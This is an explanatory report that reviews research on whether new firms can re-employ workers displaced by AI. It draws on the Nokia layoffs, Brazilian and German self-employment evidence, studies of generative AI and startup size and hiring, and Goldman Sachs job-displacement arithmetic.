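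The same mechanism could hurt a place with large AI layoffs. If a town's main employer is an insurer that lays off half its staff, people there have less to spend, so fewer new restaurants and shops are likely to open just when displaced workers need jobs.

Even if new jobs replace the lost ones, other people may get them. Suppose a town has 1,000 factory jobs and loses 400. Over the next ten years, clinics, schools and restaurants add 450 jobs. Young people who have since finished school take 300 of these, newcomers take 100, and displaced factory workers take 50. The town now has 1,050 jobs, more than before, but 350 of the 400 displaced workers did not get one of the new ones.

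Something similar happened in parts of the United States that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that total employment there more than recovered after 2010. The recovery came mostly from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, many in low-wage services. Few former factory workers moved into the growing industries, and workers who were there when the imports arrived did not fully recover their lost earnings.

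That study shows that a full recovery in local employment is weak evidence that displaced workers have recovered. It does not compare young and old firms, so it does not show how many of the new jobs were at startups.

Young firms can still improve employment for particular groups of workers. Hwang and Wallskog compared counties with different historical mixes of industries. When young firms in an industry grow nationally, counties that have long specialized in that industry tend to gain more young-firm jobs, whatever else is happening locally. These additional jobs raised employment among people with criminal records but had a much smaller effect on total county employment. A similar comparison for displaced workers would show whether they benefit from nearby startups or whether the jobs mostly go to others.

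### Nokia's displaced workers

In 2007, Nokia had half of the world market for mobile phones and about 23,000 employees in Finland. The iPhone and Android then took most of its market, and by 2013 Nokia had about 5,000 employees in Finland. *The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* (Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues, 2024) follows about 11,800 people who left Nokia during or after seven rounds of layoff negotiations between 2009 and 2012.

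About half of them had a college or university degree, and the study calls this group high-skilled. Most earlier research on mass layoffs covers factory workers in declining industries, but Nokia employed many engineers and managers, and the wider technology industry was still growing. Nokia's workers are therefore a better guide than those factory workers to what might happen to office workers displaced by AI. However, the iPhone made Nokia's phones obsolete without taking over its engineers' tasks. A programmer who had written software for Nokia phones could learn to write it for iPhones.

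Barrios-Fernández and colleagues compared these workers with people who lost jobs at other Finnish firms at about the same time. They matched the two groups by age, sex, immigration status, level and field of education, time with the employer, and county. The comparison therefore measures how Nokia's workers fared relative to other displaced workers, and leaves out the losses both groups shared.

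Three years after the negotiations, this is what the former Nokia workers were doing:

| Main activity | Low-skilled | High-skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Working for another firm | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| Unemployed | 24.7% | 15.1% |
| Running a business | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| Outside the workforce | 11.8% | 5.9% |

(The rest were studying or back at Nokia.)

Overall, the former Nokia workers were 5 percentage points more likely to be unemployed than the matched workers, and their incomes had fallen by 10% more. Much of that extra fall seems to come from losing Nokia's high pay. Before the layoffs, Nokia's workers had average incomes of about €53,000 a year, compared with €49,000 for other displaced workers. Five years later, the two groups' incomes were similar. Losing the full €4,000 lead would mean an extra drop of about 7.5%.

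Competition could also have hurt Nokia's displaced workers, because thousands of people with similar skills were looking for work at once. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues compared them only with other displaced workers in similar occupations, found that Nokia's workers still did worse, and concluded that this competition does not explain the gap between the groups. But it could have reduced both groups' chances, since they were looking for the same jobs.

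### Why so many of them started firms

About 9% of high-skilled workers who left Nokia became entrepreneurs, compared with 3 to 4% of similar workers who left other firms and of low-skilled workers who left Nokia. Most of the former Nokia workers who started firms had enough money to attempt it. Workers who agreed to leave before the negotiations ended typically received six to 18 months' salary, depending on how long they had worked at Nokia.

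In 2011 Nokia also introduced Bridge, a program that helped its workers find other jobs, retrain or start businesses. Each founder could receive €10,000 to €25,000, for up to four founders per firm. Founders had to submit a business plan and commit to working full-time in the firm for at least a year. Nokia did not take a share of their firms.

Because Nokia had already begun its layoffs in 2009, the researchers could compare people who left before and after Bridge began. High-skilled Nokia workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely than their matches to start a firm before Bridge and 5.4 points more likely afterward, so the program's estimated effect is 1.9 points. That difference could also reflect other changes that affected only Nokia's workers, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that Bridge had no effect.

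Starting their own firms helped high-skilled workers avoid unemployment. They were less likely than matched workers to find jobs at other firms, but no more likely to be unemployed, because more of them worked for themselves. Their incomes still fell further than those of the matched workers, and this gap was larger than the one among low-skilled workers.

Too few people became founders to change the average much. If each of the extra founders, about 5.4% of the high-skilled group, had earned €10,000 a year more than they would have otherwise, the group's average income would have risen by only €540, or about 1% of what Nokia's workers had earned before the layoffs. The study doesn't report founders' incomes separately, so they could have gained less than that, or earned less than they would have in a job.

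The firms they founded did about as well as other new Finnish firms in most respects, but more of them closed. About 40% were still open after eight years, compared with about half of the others. The surviving firms in all groups averaged slightly more than four employees, and less than 3% had more than 40. Founders who stayed in Nokia's own line of business, such as electronics or programming, were as likely to keep their firms open as founders in other industries. Firms that started after Bridge did no better than earlier ones.

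*Ex-Nokians Eagerly Became Entrepreneurs and Business Angels*, a 2025 brief from the Finnish research institute ETLA, seems more positive. It also finds lower survival among startups founded by former Nokia employees, but reports that their revenue grew 16% faster than that of a control group, and 50% faster when the founders had worked on innovation at Nokia. This may be consistent with the earlier study, in which surviving Nokia startups began with lower revenue than other new firms and caught up over eight years, so they must also have grown faster.

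### Other founders who lost their jobs

Few people who leave a job start a business. Among Americans changing jobs, the share who became entrepreneurs rose from 0.44% in early 2022 to 0.85% in early 2025, according to Learning News. The increase came as employers were hiring less, so some of these people may have started businesses because they couldn't find jobs.

The Community Voice (2026), using Kauffman data, reports that fewer than four in five new American businesses survived their first year in 2025, a lower share than in 2024. In every minority racial and ethnic group that Kauffman tracks, a larger share of founders had started out of necessity, which the study defines as being unemployed beforehand. That definition misses people who start a business during their notice period because they are about to lose their job.

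People who start firms out of necessity can build strong ones. Hacamo and Kleiner (2022), in *Forced Entrepreneurs*, found that Americans who finished college when unemployment was high were more likely to become entrepreneurs, and that their firms were more likely to survive, innovate and attract venture capital than firms founded by choice. Babina (2019), in *Destructive Creation at Work*, found that employees who left financially troubled firms to start their own had earned more beforehand than other founders, and that their startups grew faster.

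These people differ from most displaced workers, though. A recent graduate has no career to rebuild, and many of the employees in Babina's study could leave before their employers failed. Ana has spent her career processing claims for a large insurer and may have neither a business idea nor a list of customers. *Entrepreneurship after displacement*, which covers everyone displaced in Sweden from 2001 to 2010, finds that people from smaller firms were more likely to start businesses. Nokia was an exception, perhaps partly because of its severance payments.

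In 2009, Brazil made it much easier to register a business with at most one employee. Registration had typically taken months, but under the new rules owners could complete it online, often with a single form, and pay a fixed tax of about R$50 a month. In *Job Loss and the Distributional Effects of Self-Employment Spells*, Dal-Ri (2024) compared workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who did not. Losing a job raised the chance of registering as self-employed that year by 0.31 percentage points before the reform. The effect rose to 0.67 points afterward, which is still fewer than seven additional registrations per 1,000 people laid off.

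High earners were the most likely to start a business after displacement, but they also had the largest wage penalty if they later went back to a job. About 82% of displaced workers who did not start a business returned to formal employment, and those who started one were about 65 percentage points less likely to return. Among former high earners who went back, those who had started a business earned about 11% less than those who had not. Low earners had no clear penalty, partly because the minimum wage limited how far their pay could fall.

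These high earners may have lost some of their skills while running a business, since they tended to return to less skilled occupations. But those whose businesses failed, or who had trouble finding work in the first place, might have earned less anyway. People whose businesses did well may never have returned to jobs, so the 11% does not measure how founders fared overall. Dal-Ri also cites Norwegian research in which self-employed people who returned to jobs earned 27% less than matched workers, but those people had not necessarily been laid off.

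### Start-up subsidies and the jobs founders create

Governments can pay unemployed people to start businesses. Germany had two such programs in the early 2000s, and *Start-Up Subsidies for the Unemployed* (Caliendo and Künn, 2011) compared participants with similar unemployed people who had not joined. Several years later, participants in both programs were more likely to be working and had higher incomes. The benefits tended to be greatest for people with poor job prospects.

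This is better evidence for subsidies than a count of surviving subsidized firms, because many participants would have found work anyway. But people chose to apply, and matching them on education and work history may not account for their determination or the quality of their ideas. The results therefore apply more to helping people who already want to start a business than to persuading Ana to start one.

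The Finnish evidence is less favorable, but the Nokia comparison estimates a different effect, which is what a larger private grant, on top of generous severance pay, added to a system that already had public grants. Finland offered unemployed founders about €700 a month for up to a year if they had no other start-up funding, so some of the matched workers could have received that money.

Bridge's start-up grants in Finland cost €10.6 million. Nokia counted more than 400 Finnish firms founded through the program, but Barrios-Fernández and colleagues estimate that only about 60 would not otherwise have existed. Most of the money went to people who would have started a business anyway, so each additional firm cost about €177,000. That comes to €1,136 for each month of employment the additional firms provided in their first eight years, or about €13,600 per year of employment.

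Whether the grants are good value depends on what the people in those jobs would have done otherwise. If they would have been unemployed, the grants also saved the public money on benefits. If they left similar jobs elsewhere, the grants mostly moved employment from one firm to another. The estimate of 60 firms is also uncertain, and if the true number were 30, the cost per job would double.

Firms founded by former Nokia workers created few jobs compared with the number Nokia cut. The study identified 362 such firms, founded around the time of the layoffs. If 40% survived for eight years with an average of 4.2 employees each, they would then have employed about 610 people, equal to about 5% of the 11,800 who left Nokia.

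## How generative AI is changing startup hiring

Generative AI seems to have increased the number of American startups and reduced the number of people each one employs, so Slok and Tang could both be right. Two studies estimate the combined effect on jobs. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable change in total startup employment. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found that employment at firms under two years old grew about 7% more in industries where people use AI for more of the work. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first study also counted startups that already existed, and those shrank.

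### Job cuts at existing startups

Gupta and colleagues followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021, using data up to August 2025. They found the startups in Crunchbase and PitchBook, two databases of companies that might raise venture capital, and counted employees from LinkedIn profiles. The average startup had 11 employees and the median had six.

To measure how much of a startup's work AI could do, they looked at its staff just before the release of ChatGPT:

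Eᵢ = Σₒ sᵢₒEₒ

- Eᵢ is the AI exposure of startup i.
- sᵢₒ is the share of its employees who work in occupation o.
- Eₒ is the share of that occupation's tasks that generative AI could do.

Suppose a ten-person startup has five programmers, three salespeople and two technicians, and AI could do 60% of the programmers' tasks, 30% of the salespeople's and 10% of the technicians'. Weighted by headcount, the startup's exposure is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.41, which is also the median in the sample.

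They then estimated how exposure affected each startup after ChatGPT's release:

Yᵢₜ = βEᵢPostₜ + θᵢ + θₖₜ + θₛₜ + γXᵢθₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is an outcome for startup i in quarter t, such as its number of employees.
- Postₜ is 1 from December 2022 onward, and 0 before.
- β is the effect of full exposure compared with none.
- θᵢ is the startup's own baseline.
- θₖₜ and θₛₜ are whatever affected every startup in the same industry or state in that quarter, such as a fall in demand for software.
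- γXᵢθₜ lets startups with different founding years, sizes and earlier growth rates follow different paths.
- εᵢₜ is what remains.

In the version of the model for employment, β describes a percentage change. The estimate of −0.078 means a 7.5% fall in employment, since exp(−0.078) − 1 = −0.075.

That is the fall at a startup where AI could do every task, but nine in ten startups had an exposure of 0.50 or less. At the median exposure, the estimated fall is 3.1%, or about a third of a job at the ten-person startup.

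The 3.1% is relative to a hypothetical startup with no exposure. By the same estimate, a startup at the 90th percentile of exposure shrank by only about 2% compared with one at the 10th. When Gupta and colleagues compared the more exposed half of startups with the less exposed half, the difference was 0.6% and only weakly significant. A different measure of exposure, developed at Microsoft, gives a fall of 5.5% at the median. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

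The decline began surprisingly soon, within two quarters of ChatGPT's release. Venture capital firms were also cutting back as interest rates rose, but this is unlikely to fully explain the decline. The result holds among startups that had never raised venture capital, and when the sample excludes technology industries or startups in California and New York.

Startups whose founders could program cut employment the most. At full exposure, employment fell by about 19% if a founder had a computer science degree and by about 5% if none did. At median exposure, the 19% decline shrinks to about 8%. This is far below the one-third cuts Tang heard about, but Tang was describing only engineering teams, some months later.

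Exposure to AI reduced employment when AI could do the core tasks of people's jobs, but seems to have increased it when AI could do only side tasks. A startup that employs people to write code may need fewer of them if AI writes it. A startup whose nurses spend an hour a day on paperwork may be able to serve more patients and hire more nurses if AI does the paperwork.

Gupta and colleagues also compared 464,877 US firms on LinkedIn by age. Full exposure to AI lowered employment by about 12% at firms one to five years old and by 4% at firms six to ten years old, and raised it slightly at firms over 25. So AI exposure has reduced employment by the largest percentage at the young firms that might rehire displaced workers.

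### The people who left

Existing startups shrank because more people left, not because hiring slowed. In the payroll data on young workers in exposed occupations, by contrast, most of the decline came from weaker hiring. Startups may adjust faster because they have fewer long-term commitments to their staff.

In a typical quarter before ChatGPT, about 58 of every 1,000 startup employees left. Full exposure added about 14 more. The categories below overlap, and the effects at median exposure would be about 40% as large:

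| What the leavers did next | Extra departures per 1,000 employees per quarter |
|---|---|
| All extra departures | 14.3 |
| Went at least six months without a new job | 6.5 |
| Went at least a year without a new job | 2.8 (not significant) |
| Moved to a lower-paying job | 12.3 |
| Moved to a higher-paying job | 2.1 (not significant) |
| Became a founder | 0.8 (not significant) |

Nearly half of the extra departures led to at least six months without a job, and most led to lower pay. Few of these people started their own companies. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the extra departures were involuntary. That seems likely, although LinkedIn profiles don't record why someone left.

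The pay figures are estimates too. Revelio Labs, which compiled the profiles, predicts each person's salary from their role, seniority, employer and location. If a laid-off programmer joins a similar company in the same role for $10,000 less than her new colleagues earn, her estimated salary won't reflect the loss. The data therefore miss some of the losses that matter most after a layoff, such as losing a job that suited the worker unusually well. Gaps between jobs are also uncertain, because someone who seems to be out of work may be freelancing or slow to update their profile.

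Junior staff and people in hands-on roles were the most likely to go. At full exposure, the share of staff at manager level or above rose by 1.8 percentage points, from about 59%. Someone like Ana would have had trouble keeping a routine job at one of these startups, let alone getting one.

### More new firms

Gupta and colleagues estimated generative AI's effect on new startups by dividing the country into 8,665 markets, each consisting of one industry in one state. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new startups rose by about 6% more in the half of these markets more exposed to generative AI than in the other half. Venture capital firms that had invested heavily in exposed markets also spread their money more widely, making about 8% more first investments, each about 12% smaller, while spending about the same in total.

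Bena and colleagues measured exposure to AI by how people use it rather than what it could do. They scored each occupation using the share of conversations with Anthropic's Claude in December 2024 that involved each of its work tasks. An industry's score is the average across its occupations, weighted by employment. Software publishers score 0.12 and nursing homes 0.001. The study compares industries above the median score with those below it. Car dealers are close to the median.

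In 2020 to 2024 data from Data Axle, a commercial database of US businesses, the number of new firms rose by over 20% more in AI-exposed industries than in other industries after 2022. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 47%.

There are other reasons to treat the 20% figure cautiously. Judging by its averages, the study's data contain only about 18,000 new firms a year, while Census Bureau projections imply more than 300,000 new employers. The method also gives each industry equal weight, so an increase from 10 new firms to 12 counts about as much as one from 1,000 to 1,200. Bena and colleagues found much smaller effects in Census data on business applications, which are far more complete but divide the economy into only about 17 sectors.

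In *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, Marchesi and Tang found more firm creation in AI-compatible industries by late 2023 and no change in the rate of firm dissolution. Their 2026 paper, which *AI and the Two Margins of Work* summarizes, measures how much AI can help with the tasks of starting a firm. It puts the increase in firm creation at more than 10% and finds that the new firms are more likely to survive and grow.

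| Study | What it counted | Extra increase where AI exposure is high |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | New startups in the Crunchbase and PitchBook data | About 6% |
| Bena and colleagues | New firms in Data Axle | Over 20% |
| Bena and colleagues | Business applications | About 4% |
| Bena and colleagues | Applicants projected to hire within a year | About 6% |
| Marchesi and Tang | New firms | Over 10% |

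The studies define exposure differently, but they all find an increase. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in China by comparing small areas with more and less AI expertise. After ChatGPT's release, firm registrations rose sharply in the areas with more expertise, enough to account for 6% of all new firms in China. Small firms made up the entire increase, and fewer large firms opened.

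Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. Launches increased after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of solo founders, but teams still dominated the top of the rankings. The teams' advantage matters for employment because a few very successful startups usually create most startup jobs.

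OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. Most of the businesses were outside technology, such as restaurants, online stores and beauty practices. The estimate includes people who already owned a business and people who never opened one, and OpenAI has an interest in reporting a high figure.

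Bena and colleagues found that entry into exposed industries rose by about 25% outside California, Massachusetts and New York, but did not change in those three states, where venture capital is concentrated. If the new firms hire, this could help displaced workers who can't move to San Francisco or Boston.

### Whether layoffs produced the new founders

Bena and colleagues think laid-off workers did not start many of these firms. If they had, the firms would be providing work for some displaced people even without hiring anyone. After 2022, founders in exposed industries became about 4 percentage points more likely to have come from a fast-growing employer, compared with an average of 10%. Their previous pay, relative to that of founders in less exposed industries, was about the same as earlier founders' had been, and they were no more likely to take a pay cut when they started their firms.

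This evidence is only moderately strong because the researchers found profiles for the founders of only about a third of the startups, and because a growing company can still lay people off. The share of founders from shrinking employers rose by 2.7 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, but the estimate is also compatible with a rise of nearly 7 points.

Marchesi and Tang's earlier results show that workers in AI-compatible occupations became more likely to move into self-employment. This could be consistent with the finding that few people who left exposed startups became founders, because self-employed workers include freelance designers, for example, and most workers in these occupations had never worked at a startup.

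### Smaller teams and different jobs

Bena and colleagues linked 42,537 Crunchbase companies founded between 2020 and 2024 to LinkedIn profiles to count each company's employees at the end of its founding year. The average was 4.6. After 2022, startups in exposed industries had about 1.1 fewer employees than the earlier pattern would predict, a fall of nearly 25%. Adjusting for the type of business reduces this to about 21%.

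Gupta and colleagues found a smaller decline, of about 7%, in the size of new startups in exposed markets. New companies are often missing from LinkedIn, or their employees haven't updated their profiles, which could make recent startups look smaller than they are. But Bena and colleagues found no similar rise in one-person startups in less exposed industries, so missing or outdated profiles probably don't explain the whole difference.

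About three-quarters of the lost jobs were in occupations that people rarely use Claude for, and the rest were in occupations with moderate use. The number of employees per startup in the most exposed occupations, such as programming, hardly changed. Software developers rose from 6.6% to 11.3% of startup employees, while the shares of chief executives, marketing managers and operations managers fell. A three-person startup needs someone to build the product but may not need anyone to coordinate the work.

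The two studies cover different firms, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that existing startups kept their managers and lost junior staff. An existing startup that shrinks may keep the people who know the business best, while a new one may never hire a layer of managers.

Startups can also avoid hiring beginners. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports on research from Harvard and INSEAD, which found that startups built around AI are smaller and have more senior staff than their peers. Their entry-level hiring is 15% lower. A displaced engineer with 15 years of experience may benefit from this preference. Ana is also experienced, but in work that these companies may never have employed people to do.

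*Jedes vierte Startup hat auf Neueinstellungen verzichtet* (2026) reports that German startups are also shrinking, from an average of 13 employees to 12 in the year to August 2026. AI had led a quarter of startups to decide against hiring someone and about one in six to hire additional people. These are shares of companies rather than jobs, so they do not show the net effect on employment.

The best-known examples are more extreme. TurboAI, which turns lecture notes into flashcards and quizzes, has 13 employees and earns about $1 million a month. Co-founder Rudy Arora told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company would have needed over 100 people two and a half years earlier. If that is right, it would take about eight such companies to provide as many jobs as one would have then. But Arora's estimate is a guess about a hypothetical company, which might not have made enough money to employ 100 people.

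### Why the two studies disagree about total jobs

Gupta and colleagues' main employment result covers both new and existing startups, while Bena and colleagues report separate results for firms under two years old and for older firms of every kind. Their estimates for new firms are close:

| | Gupta and colleagues | Bena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Startups in Crunchbase and PitchBook | All types of employers |
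| Source of job counts | LinkedIn profiles | Census Quarterly Workforce Indicators |
| What they compare | Combinations of industry and state | Industries |
| Last year of data | 2025 | 2024 |
| Change in employment at new firms | About +5.5% | About +7.4% |
| Change in the wider group | −0.6% at all startups (not significant) | +3.4% at older firms (not significant) |

Both estimates for new firms are significant only at the 10% level, so neither study firmly rules out that employment at these firms stayed the same or fell slightly.

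New startups employ too few people for an increase of this size to change total startup employment much. In the average market, they employed about five of the roughly 65 people working at startups. A 5.5% increase would add less than a third of a job, and a 0.5% cut at existing startups would cancel that out. Elena Simintzi, one of the researchers, put the result positively in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*: "we can create not more jobs, but more firms."

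Bena and colleagues attribute their estimated 7% employment gain to additional firms more than offsetting smaller teams. But if there are 20% more firms and each is 25% smaller, employment is 1.2 × 0.75, or 90% of what it would have been, which is a 10% loss. The estimates probably conflict because they come from different sources. The team-size estimate covers Crunchbase companies, many of them in technology, while the employment estimate covers new employers of all kinds. The employment estimate is the better guide to total employment because it measures jobs directly, but it is weaker evidence that AI-exposed startups are numerous enough to offset their smaller teams.

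### A relative gain is not a national gain

Both studies compare industries more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. This removes any effect the two groups share, so neither study measures how many jobs AI has added or removed across the country.

Suppose young firms employ 1,000 people in software and 1,000 in catering, and two years later they employ 950 in software and 880 in catering. They have lost 170 jobs in total, but a study like these would report a gain of about 8%, because employment in software has risen by that much relative to catering.

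The error could also go the other way. If AI also makes it easier to start a catering business, the comparison misses the gain that both industries share. If software startups hire people who would otherwise have worked for catering startups, the comparison counts each move as a gain for software and a loss for catering, although the move creates no new job.

More recent national data do not yet show an effect. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* compares industries using Bureau of Labor Statistics data through the first quarter of 2026. Since late 2022, industries more exposed to AI have not gained more jobs from newly opened workplaces than others in the same sector, nor have they lost significantly more jobs at existing workplaces. The data combine startups with new branches of old firms, which could obscure an increase in startup jobs, but they make a large increase less likely.

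The data in the two startup studies also end too early to settle the question, because many companies have adopted AI since then. About 17% of US employers used AI in some part of their business in November 2025, and about 24% did by October 2026, according to the Census Bureau survey cited in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*.

Neither study follows people displaced elsewhere, which is the most important gap. Gupta and colleagues track people who left startups, and Bena and colleagues look at the founders and staff of new startups. Neither study can show whether an insurance worker who lost her job to AI became more likely to find work at a new firm.

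### Higher average pay at new firms

Bena and colleagues found that average monthly earnings at firms under two years old rose by $222 more in exposed industries than in others, about 5% of these firms' $4,624 average. Pay at older firms did not change significantly. Bena and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that new firms want more workers.

Average pay at startups can rise even if pay for each job stays the same. Imagine a startup with two engineers who earn $8,000 a month and two assistants who earn $4,000. The average is $6,000. If a similar startup opens a year later and uses AI in place of one assistant, its average is $6,667, or 11% higher, although it pays engineers and assistants the same wages as the first startup.

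The shift from other jobs toward software development suggests that average earnings at new firms may have risen partly because the mix of workers changed. Average monthly earnings also rise when people work longer hours. Only a comparison of the same workers, like those in earlier studies of the pay gap between young and older firms, could show whether new firms now pay the same person more.

Average pay at existing startups does not seem to have risen. Full exposure reduced estimated payroll by 8.6%, slightly more than it reduced headcount.

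Even if the whole $222 were a raise, average monthly pay at new firms would rise from $4,624 to $4,846, still about 8% below the $5,249 at older firms. The raise would make up for only a small part of what Ben lost in the layoff.

### Whether lean startups will hire later

Slok's argument depends on what happens as the new companies grow. Startups that use AI to test more ideas might lose less money when they fail and find good products sooner. Once they have paying customers, they may need people for sales, support and deliveries.

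Some evidence suggests that generative AI could help startups hire more people. Gupta and colleagues estimate that full exposure to generative AI made startups 21% more likely to raise venture capital in a given quarter and about 25% more likely to rank in the top fifth for sales. These companies should be better able to afford new staff. Marchesi and Tang also find that new firms in AI-compatible industries grow faster.

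Despite the extra money, employment at exposed startups was still below the expected level in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Startups used to raise money largely to hire people, but some may now spend it on AI and advertising instead. TurboAI raised $750,000 and has preferred not to spend it because it is already profitable.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* makes the most detailed case for a delay, using a model in which AI immediately reduces the work needed for existing products, while new products take time to develop and sell. If AI suddenly became 50% more efficient, paid hours would fall by 4.6% and take about three years to recover. If the same improvement were spread over about seven years, which the paper presents as more realistic, hours would fall by at most 0.23% and recover after about seven years. After 15 years, they would be about 0.3% higher than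 without the improvement.

The later gain is small and depends on the assumptions. In the model, people work somewhat less as their incomes rise. If that response is stronger, paid hours are still about 0.5% lower 15 years after the sudden improvement. The model also assumes that new products need workers once they are on the market. If AI agents could do most of that work too, the recovery could be weaker. Current data cannot settle this, because a small dip followed by a slow recovery would look almost the same as no effect.

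Because exposed startups open with fewer employees than earlier ones, they would have to grow much faster to provide the same number of jobs. A startup that opens with eight people reaches 12 by growing 50%, while one that opens with six has to double.

If startups stay small, their pay could be lower too, since the smallest Danish startups paid much less than the largest. An American company that earns $1 million a month with 13 people can probably pay far better than a typical Danish startup of that size, so the link between size and pay may weaken. But most small startups will never earn anywhere near that much.

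Some of the work may go to freelancers instead of employees. A 2026 report by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, which *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and more hours than similar work, but not higher hourly rates. A displaced worker could earn a living from such projects, but she would have to find each one herself and usually buy her own health insurance.

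If a startup founded this year doesn't hire a customer service team until 2030, those jobs will support Slok's argument but come too late to help someone laid off today.

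## A calculation of how many displaced workers new firms could absorb

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, now expects AI to displace about 15 million American workers over ten years, or 9% of the workforce, but he doesn't expect lasting mass unemployment. In the Goldman Sachs podcast episode *How will AI impact the labor market*, he said the United States creates around 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million. By his estimate, creating jobs 5% faster would be more than enough to reemploy everyone AI displaces.

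The arithmetic is right but leaves no margin. Five percent of 30 million is 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over ten years. To provide all of those jobs themselves, new firms would have to create nearly twice as many lasting jobs as they do now.

### Where the 15 million comes from

Goldman expects AI to raise productivity by 15% once companies have fully adopted it. In the past, each 1% productivity gain from new technology raised the job destruction rate by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points over the next two years, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Multiplying by 15 gives 7.5 to 9% of workers, or about 12.5 to 15 million jobs.

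Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) gave an earlier displacement estimate of 6 to 7%, with a range of 3 to 14%, or about 5 to 23 million people. The estimate relied on changes in unemployment, which leave out people who quickly find another job.

The 15 million also leaves out people who never get hired. Briggs estimated in October that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). About 5 million more people would then need work, and job creation would have to rise by almost 7% to employ both groups.

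Displacement is still far below the forecast pace. Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 60,000 a year, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Briggs estimates that AI currently reduces job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, about a tenth of the pace he forecasts.

### What the 5% assumes

People already fill the 30 million jobs that employers create each year. These people include graduates, workers changing jobs and people laid off for reasons unrelated to AI. If a worker displaced by AI gets one of these jobs, somebody else doesn't, so only additional jobs can reduce the total number of people without work.

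Briggs expects technology to create additional jobs because it has done so before, and he attributes around 85% of job growth over the past 80 years to new kinds of work that technology made possible. This is good evidence that new occupations eventually appear, but little evidence about whether they appear within a year or two of a layoff. Briggs calls the speed of job creation the bigger question. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who spoke on the same podcast, doubts that job creation has to keep up, and he expects limited net job losses over the next five years.

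The 5% is also based on the assumption that displaced workers can do the new jobs and live close enough to take them. Evan Tylenda, a Goldman analyst, thinks many displaced knowledge workers may be poorly suited to the jobs most in demand. These include low-wage jobs such as cleaning and home health care, and technical jobs such as electrician and lineworker, according to Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026). Briggs's calculation would count either kind of job as a success. Ana could probably start as a home health aide within weeks, but at a much lower wage than she earned at the insurer. To become an electrician, she would need years of training and might have to move to wherever companies are building data centers.

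Briggs's 30 million also appears to include short-lived jobs, like those at the beach café. It closely matches the sum of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly figures for 2025 (30.3 million jobs created and 30.0 million destroyed), which counts such jobs. The annual figure is much lower. Private employers created 13.1 million jobs in the year to March 2019, according to data published by Akbar Sadeghi, an economist at the Bureau.

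Employers would have to create about 11% more jobs, instead of 5% more, to add 1.5 million by that measure. The 11% may be slightly too high, since some of the jobs AI eliminates could be temporary too.

### New firms alone

The same calculation works for new firms:

Required rise = D / (G × s)

- D is the number of workers displaced per year.
- G is the number of jobs all employers create per year.
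- s is new firms' share of those jobs.

Suppose firms under two years old create 15% of 30 million jobs, or 4.5 million. To employ 1.5 million displaced workers a year, they would have to create a third more. The annual figures give less encouraging results:

| Firms | Jobs created, year to March 2019 | Share of all jobs created | Required rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 13.1 million | 100% | 11% |
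| Firms under five years old | 3.2 million | 25% | 46% |
| Startups (under one year old) | 1.7 million | 13% | 89% |

(The Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly figures show opening firms creating 4.0 million jobs in 2024, but openings include seasonal businesses that reopen.)

Even these figures are too optimistic, because many jobs at young firms soon disappear. Firms aged one to four created 1.5 million jobs in the year to March 2019 but destroyed 1.3 million, a net gain of about 0.2 million. Adding the 1.7 million jobs at startups brings the total to 1.9 million.

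Census data give almost the same total. The Census Bureau (2018) counted 2.5 million jobs at startups in 2015, about 50% more than Sadeghi's figure for that year. But if 80% of those jobs remain after five years, as in the earlier Census estimates, 2.0 million are left.

New firms therefore add roughly 2 million lasting jobs a year, meaning jobs that still exist after about five years, even if the people who first held them have left. To employ another 1.5 million people a year, new firms would have to create 75% more of these jobs. Some would still disappear later. Issues in Labor Statistics (2010) found that workplaces that opened in the year to March 1994, including new branches of older firms, employed 62% as many people in 2009 as they had at first.

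Job creation at new firms has not risen by anything close to 75% in recent decades. *What does the pandemic surge in (U.S.) startups mean?* (Decker 2025) reports that after the pandemic surge in business applications, new firms created 1.9 million jobs a year from 2022 to 2024. That was the most since 2007, but only about 12% more than in 2019. In Sadeghi's data, which begin in 1994, startups created the most jobs in 2000, 27% more than in 2019. Bena and colleagues estimated that employment rose 7.4% in exposed industries. If AI raised lasting job creation at all new firms by the same percentage, the extra jobs would employ about a tenth of the people Briggs expects AI to displace.

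Older firms, which create about three-quarters of all jobs, could also absorb displaced workers. If firms of every age created 11% more jobs, there would be enough for every displaced worker. Startups achieved about that increase after the pandemic, but all employers would have to sustain it for ten years.

### Ten years or three

If AI displaces the same 15 million people in three years instead of ten, they will need 5 million additional jobs a year. New firms would have to create 250% more lasting jobs, and employers as a whole 38% more jobs by the annual measure.

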